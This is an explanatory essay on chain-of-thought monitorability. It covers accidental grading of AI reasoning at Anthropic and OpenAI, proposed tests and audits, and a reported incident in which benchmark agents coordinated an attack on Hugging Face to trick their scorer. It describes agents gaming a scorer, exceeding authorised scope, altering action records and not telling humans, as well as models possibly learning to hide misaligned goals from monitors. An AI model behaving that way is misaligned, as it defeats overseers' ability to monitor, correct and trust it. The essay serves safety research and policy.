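Redwood estimated that a few hours' work should have been enough to notice the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That looks optimistic for Opus 4.6. At the 0.2% leak rate estimated in August, 100 random samples would miss the problem about four times in five. Redwood's criticism is more convincing for Mythos Preview. According to a news report on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic's new controls are meant to bring leakage below 0.1% of episodes. At a rate of exactly 0.1%, staff would have to read about 3,000 random samples to have a 95% chance of finding a leak.

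They could do better by reading a few samples from every environment. If a leak comes from a fault in one environment, most episodes there will probably show it, even if that environment is a small part of the run. Redwood acknowledged that developers may not have a representative set of environments until they have trained a first model, which is a problem for either method.

Redwood also proposed an automated test in which software takes a random transcript, changes only the reasoning and runs the grader again. In the basket example, it would swap the candid reasoning for the disguised version and keep the same edit to the test file. If the reward changes by more than it does when the grader scores the same transcript twice, the grader must be using the reasoning. The test can cover a huge number of transcripts, but it can miss an effect smaller than the grader's normal variation. Redwood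 thought one person could, in a couple of weeks, set up a process that caught most faulty environments before training.

That would have protected Mythos Preview's reasoning with little effort. Redwood also worried about future models, because it expects companies to delegate much of their development work to AI systems that try hardest on whatever someone is likely to check. Such systems could easily overlook a grader that receives a few extra lines of text, because this mistake seldom causes a visible failure.

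Redwood did not consider the incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company's risk report relied little on monitorable reasoning. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models, but did not think accidental grading was the main reason. Greenblatt thought Claude's weak distinction between thinking and output mattered more, since it makes spillover easier. Another possible reason is that the transcripts used early in training contain cases where a model clearly worked something out without writing it down.

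### What OpenAI found in its own training

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. It noted that stated intentions to misbehave seemed to appear quite readily in the reasoning of o3 and other OpenAI models. OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning too, so such statements were poor evidence that a model's reasoning had not been graded.

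OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought and used it to scan earlier training runs. According to Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's findings, the scan showed that language-model graders had been able to read the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader graded 1.5% of trajectories, which are complete attempts including the model's reasoning and actions.

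OpenAI concluded that the leaks probably had no substantial effect on monitorability, for two main reasons. The first was that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on graders' scores. OpenAI compared scores from a grader that could read the reasoning with scores from one that couldn't. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different prompts.

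The other reason came from the trained models. OpenAI found that its monitorability score, g-mean², stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the leak, and the score was unaffected. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that Redwood's reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. The reviewer had considered a large, obvious effect plausible before seeing the evidence, which makes such an effect unlikely.

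The remaining concern is that these measurements could miss small or narrow effects. If two graders without access to the reasoning disagree on, say, 3% of attempts because their prompts differ, OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that access to the reasoning changes another 1% of scores. Redwood suggested a more sensitive measure of how much of the reward depended on the reasoning. OpenAI could average the scores over several prompts for each kind of grader, then divide the difference between the two averages by the normal spread of rewards.

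### A rare admission that disappears

The scenario mentioned earlier, in which a model learns to leave out only its mentions of misaligned goals, fits everything OpenAI measured. Redwood put numbers on it. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking reveals such a goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only there. The share of all trajectories in which the leak changes the reward is then

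$$1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.015 \times 0.001 = 1.5\times 10^{-5},$$

or 0.0015%. The review prints $1.5\times 10^{-4}$, which is ten times too high for this scenario. That figure would be right if the reasoning affected 1% of the graded trajectories, the share that a footnote in the review uses.

A share this small can still mean a lot of training. OpenAI has not published the size of the run, but Redwood guessed that it might have involved ten trillion tokens. The corrected share of that is 150 million tokens. If the average trajectory had 100,000 tokens, the run would have 100 million trajectories. The leaky grader would score 1.5 million of them, and 1,500 of those would reveal the goal and lose reward for it.

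Redwood used a simple rule to compare weak and strong pressure. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth as much variation in the reward as everything else combined, training on 10,000 trajectories should change the reasoning about as much as training on one trajectory with a reward based entirely on reasoning. Redwood thinks the rule is roughly right when each update is small, but knows of no strong evidence either way. Redwood argued that even a tiny fraction of a frontier run might exceed the amount of training in nearly all research on how quickly monitorability declines. The arithmetic slip weakens that argument for this scenario, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much without knowing the real size of the run.

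The share of altered rewards is also a poor measure of the pressure on admissions. In the resampling model used earlier for penalties on cheating, suppose the leaky grader sees 1.5% of admissions and halves the reward of each one it sees. An admission then reduces the reward by 0.75% on average. After 100 rounds of training, admissions are 47% as common as at the start, and after 300 rounds, 10%. The decline is almost the same whether they start at 0.1% of trajectories or 1%. Their rarity mainly makes the pressure harder to notice, because the average reward hardly changes.

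Real training might be much slower than this. Training can discourage admissions only when the model makes them, and with so few examples, random variation could outweigh the effect. The model might also learn to avoid admissions only on the kinds of task that the leaky grader scored. But a model may lose a habit of mentioning a goal more easily than it loses reasoning it needs to complete a task.

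OpenAI ran several experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one graded the reasoning in more samples than the training of any affected released model had. This grading did not change the properties that OpenAI studied, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood found this evidence compelling for those properties. But reinforcement learning may change different properties at different speeds, so Redwood wanted OpenAI to repeat the experiments with rare admissions of misaligned goals.

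OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough transcripts to know that the model never revealed such goals as often as 0.1% of the time. Staff would find it harder to rule out the loss of a milder warning sign, since they might not have recognised it before it disappeared.

The reviewer gave only about a 3% chance that the leaks had taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying things. Even if they had, the models' reasoning would probably reveal attempts to take damaging actions. Monitors that block such actions would work about as well as before, but researchers would have lost evidence about the models' goals. The models might also do subtle harm that didn't require written reasoning, and later models trained on their outputs could pick up the same problem.

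Redwood also considered the possibility that the grader nearly always ignores the reasoning but changes its score by one point out of ten because of it in 1% of cases. This pressure would be spread over many kinds of reasoning, so Redwood expected any dangerous damage to show up in the monitorability score.

### The missing comparison model

Leaks in released models show what happens at the scale and with the graders that developers actually use. But to measure a leak's effect, a developer needs a second model trained the same way without the leak. Training one is expensive, and of these cases only GPT-5.4 Instant has such a comparison. It is a single pair of runs, which can reveal a large difference but not a small one, because runs with the same setup can turn out differently. In Zhou and Tao's much smaller experiment, runs with the same penalty ended with anything from little cheating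 to almost constant cheating.

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI could compare only earlier and later stages of the same run, so a steady monitorability score does not rule out an effect from the leak. In the two older models OpenAI had tracked, monitorability rose early in reinforcement learning. If it would otherwise have risen in GPT-5.4 Thinking too, the leak could have cancelled the improvement and left the score flat.

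A commenter on Redwood's post about Anthropic wondered whether Claude's control over its reasoning differs between the three areas the leak affected and software engineering, which it did not affect. Testing this would require no new training. A clear difference could point to an effect of the leak, though the areas differ in other ways too. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence that the leak had no effect, since the model uses the same parameters for all its work and the effect could have spread to software engineering.

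Outsiders also have to decide how far to trust a company's account of its own mistake. OpenAI gave Redwood an early draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication, but it kept the scale of its reinforcement learning confidential. The reviewer thought OpenAI's case looked very reasonable if the missing details supported it, but not at all convincing to a reader who assumed the company had selected its evidence to look good.

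Redwood suspects that spillover from rewards on outputs and fine-tuning on text from earlier models both matter more for monitorability than these small leaks. It therefore warned activists and AI companies against focusing too much on keeping graders away from reasoning. Fine-tuning on earlier models' text also makes it harder to find a comparison model. A developer can rerun reinforcement learning with a repaired grader, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant, but if both versions first learn from the outputs of an older model that had a leak, that leak affects them both.

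## What developers have promised, and what is lost if reasoning cannot be read

The public learned of the grading accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies disclosed them. Both companies' policies of keeping reasoning away from graders are voluntary, so their value depends on how firmly each company has committed to its policy and whether anyone else can check that it is followed.

### What the companies say

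OpenAI describes leaving reasoning unsupervised as an aim. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process". "Strived" leaves room for failure, and OpenAI's graders had read some reasoning by accident. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra similarly calls preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program".

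Pachocki adds that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it, and only secondarily to stop rivals from training on it. But outsiders therefore can't read the reasoning to judge how much it reveals.

In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought, and it has since designed controls to keep leaks below 0.1% of training episodes. That figure makes its position easier to test than OpenAI's, at least for someone with access to the training records.

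Google DeepMind has addressed the measurement of monitorability, or how much a model's reasoning reveals. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the speaker welcomed the discussion of monitorability in recent system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But a company can measure monitorability without promising anything about its graders.

DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models, disclosed that two of the rewards used to train R1 depended on the model's reasoning. The disclosure covers only R1 and isn't a policy for later models.

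| Developer | What it has said | Kind of statement | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It has "strived" not to supervise reasoning | Aim | Training records that OpenAI agrees to share |
| Anthropic | It does not train on reasoning, and its controls should keep leaks below 0.1% of episodes | Practice, with a target for errors | Training records that Anthropic agrees to share |
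| Google DeepMind | Its system cards discuss monitorability | Measurement, with no commitment on grading | Published results |
| DeepSeek | R1's harmlessness and language rewards read the reasoning | Account of one model's training | The model's raw reasoning, but not what its graders received |

None of these statements is a firm rule. A firm rule would specify which graders it covers, how much leakage counts as a breach and what the company must do after one. R1's open weights let anyone run the model and measure how much its reasoning reveals, but outsiders can't use them to check what its graders read, because the finished model contains no record of it.

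### What researchers asked for in July 2025

In a joint paper, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other organisations asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. The researchers wrote as individuals, so the paper doesn't bind their employers.

They suggested several kinds of measurement. Another model could rate how clear the reasoning is, or researchers could test how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. They could also alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or count how often monitors catch misbehaviour in realistic tasks. They cautioned that accuracy alone doesn't show whether a monitor will prevent harm. A monitor that raises many false alarms may still be useful if the developer can easily have the model try again. An accurate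 monitor may fail if the model tries to evade it.

The paper asked developers to publish their results, methods and limitations in system cards, unless the tests prove to have no safety value. It also gave examples of how the scores might affect decisions. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer considering an architecture that would make the model's reasoning unreadable to monitors might decide against it, or use it and explain why in the system card.

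A developer could grade reasoning and still follow the recommendations, as long as it measured the effect, published the results and weighed them.

OpenAI has acted on the first two requests. It built a large set of tests, and its system card for Astra reported an unflattering decline. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI gave the decline enough weight. It released Astra anyway, arguing that the model's alignment is the main protection and saying that it would monitor all external use in which the model uses tools.

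As evidence of better alignment, OpenAI reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor that raised the flags read the models' reasoning, part of that drop could come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. For example, if Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90, while Astra misbehaved 60 times and the monitor caught 45, flags would fall by half but misbehaviour by only 40%.

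### The EU's reporting duty

According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to send the monitorability reports requested in the joint paper to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. The duty to report a decline in monitorability doesn't set a minimum level or stop developers from grading reasoning. Users and outside researchers still depend on what companies choose to publish.

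The Commission has had stronger powers since August 2, 2026. It can demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). In principle, the AI Office could ask for samples of exactly what a company's graders received, which would directly test a claim that the company doesn't grade reasoning.

Martino Lena objects that companies still largely set their own definitions and decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation. For example, two companies could both report stable monitorability after using different tests and monitors. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

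### What the Hugging Face investigators learned

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit one specified software flaw. The agents were meant to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

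The agents' reasoning suggested that their main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many also looked for solutions, and someone who saw only the intrusion might assume that the agents wanted to steal answers. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended. Many agents had concluded that theirs was one of them. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the scorer was the primary motive for around 60, and solutions or records for roughly 30. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not check them in detail.

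The reasoning also showed that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These statements make an innocent misunderstanding much less likely, at least for those agents. Ethical doubts occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering.

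A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them followed through. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Others raised concerns on the message board, which they treated as an authority. Without the reasoning, investigators would have seen only that no agent had told a human. They could not have distinguished agents that decided against it from agents that never thought of it.

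The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and many therefore took an interest in altering the record of their actions. They showed no similar interest in altering their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR suggests that the agents may have had in mind OpenAI's efforts to avoid training on chains of thought, or that reinforcement learning had taught them not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning. They might also have got the idea from the benchmark's paper or from general knowledge of how scorers work.

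This is some of the best evidence outside controlled experiments that models leave plans visible when they expect to be judged on their actions. It is still weak evidence about the cause, because about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model and OpenAI redacted details of the model's training.

### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI chose the dates to examine. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose during training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators also couldn't run the internal model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They therefore couldn't test, for example, whether more agents would have reported the attack if there had been an easy way to do so.

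Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so METR gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing. METR could not rule out that the model had lied.

Some searches covered few transcripts. The investigators ran classifiers over 10 to 30 transcripts to find out whether agents understood that their behaviour was unintended, and saw no agent conclude that the attack was part of the task. If 5% of agents had concluded this, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about 21% of the time, and a sample of 10 about 60% of the time.

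The investigators' records were also incomplete, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained altered records of actions, all in small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out better-hidden changes. Readers of its report have less evidence, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning and had it paraphrase the rest.

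Even complete, unaltered reasoning may not show why a model acted. The loan experiment showed that a model can cite reasons that did not drive its decision. An agent that wrote about helping its peers may have joined for that reason, or it may have written a plausible explanation for something it was going to do anyway. The investigators would have needed controlled tests on the model to tell the difference.

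Greenblatt later wrote that the investigation would have been greatly undermined if the agents had reasoned inside the network instead of in text. The messages would still have shown who coordinated the attack and how agents pressured each other to take part. But an agent writes messages for other agents, and much of the evidence about individual agents' knowledge and goals came from their reasoning.

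Readable reasoning also helps only if someone reads it in time. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's estimate, from its report on the incident, that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. Henry also notes that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions examining the model's internals, and warns that a monitor would have been reading text that the agents were trying to edit. This warning applies more to the record of the agents' actions than to their reasoning, which METR found they had little interest in changing.

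### The argument over a shared limit

The dispute about unreadable reasoning became public two days before Astra's release, when The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Greenblatt said that if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model does in its internal activations instead of in words.

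Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race toward models that cannot be monitored. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that the company was committed to keeping reasoning interpretable, as Kahn reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026). In the earlier example of a 1,000-step plan, doubling the depth of a 100-layer model would cut the number of times the plan must pass through the text from nine to four, which would weaken monitoring but leave much of the plan in writing.

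Some critics were relieved by the reply but worried about what other companies would do. If more internal reasoning makes models better or cheaper, a developer that refuses to use it may lose customers to one that does. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, hoped the leading companies would jointly commit never to train a frontier-scale model with reasoning that monitors cannot follow. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to help set an industry standard, and said this would need careful technical specifications and political will.

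The specifications matter because a limit could apply to a model's architecture or to the resulting monitorability. A cap on the number of steps between words is easy to state, and an auditor with access to the model could verify it. But if Pachocki is right that Astra's decline mostly had other causes, a cap would not have prevented most of it. A minimum monitorability score would apply whatever the cause, but companies would have to agree on the tests and the monitor, and could then select models that do well on those tests.

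The Stack quotes OpenAI's promise to "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. This goes further than calling monitorability a goal, but the statement does not define the limit. The exception is reasonable in principle, since a reliable way to inspect a model's internals could make written reasoning less important. But the wording lets OpenAI decide when the limit has been reached and whether the new evidence is good enough.

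### Audits and law

Dean W. Ball, who writes on AI policy, saw the panic as a reason to set up independent audits. Ball wrote that people were arguing on social media about technical claims with almost no reliable information, as if investors had to guess at companies' finances instead of reading audited accounts. Ball wanted legislation that would let independent experts examine the companies' architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed but replied that until such audits exist, the remaining option is public argument, some of it ill-informed.

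The argument for audits is strong because many of the disputed facts are easy to establish from inside a company. An auditor could count a model's loops, sample the text its graders receive and rerun its monitorability tests. Auditors would have more trouble detecting spillover from rewards on outputs, which leaves no obvious error. They might need a second model, trained without the suspect reward, for comparison.

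Pachocki also calls for turning companies' voluntary safety policies into "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. This is an admission that voluntary restraint may not be enough, and it is notable because his company had just released a less monitorable model.

In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue for law on the grounds that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. They also argue that gains in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI systems. The Hugging Face case supports this argument, because the evidence that agents recognised the limits of their task and carried on came largely from their reasoning. Anyone assigning responsibility would want to know whether the agents had simply misunderstood their instructions.

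State laws in the United States require AI developers to report safety incidents, but not to investigate them in any particular way or to keep particular evidence, as LaRoche shows in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026). A company could therefore report an incident on time and still have kept none of the model's reasoning for investigators to read.

METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That access would address two of the largest gaps in METR's own investigation. METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by AI agents, including faked results and escapes from test environments.

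### Causes that a rule on grading would not touch

Redwood's warning against focusing too much on graders applies to these proposals too. OpenAI's November study examined factors, from pretraining to model-generated data, that can make a model harder to monitor even if no grader reads its reasoning. It didn't compare them with accidental grading, so it doesn't show which matters most.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI goes further, arguing that legible reasoning was always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard and that strategies depending on it will eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, while it is useful and has no replacement yet. The two disagree less about grading than about how much to rely on monitoring. Someone who expects written reasoning to lose its value within a few years could still want to protect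 it until then, while investing in other methods.

A rule on grading also requires developers to give up far less than tackling the other causes would. A developer can fix a leaking grader without making its model less capable, but giving up better pretraining or a more efficient architecture could weaken the product. Companies may therefore adopt only this measure and present it as the whole solution. If a company reports in its system card that no grader read the reasoning but gives no monitorability scores, readers learn that it avoided one cause of decline, but not whether a monitor can still catch the model cheating.
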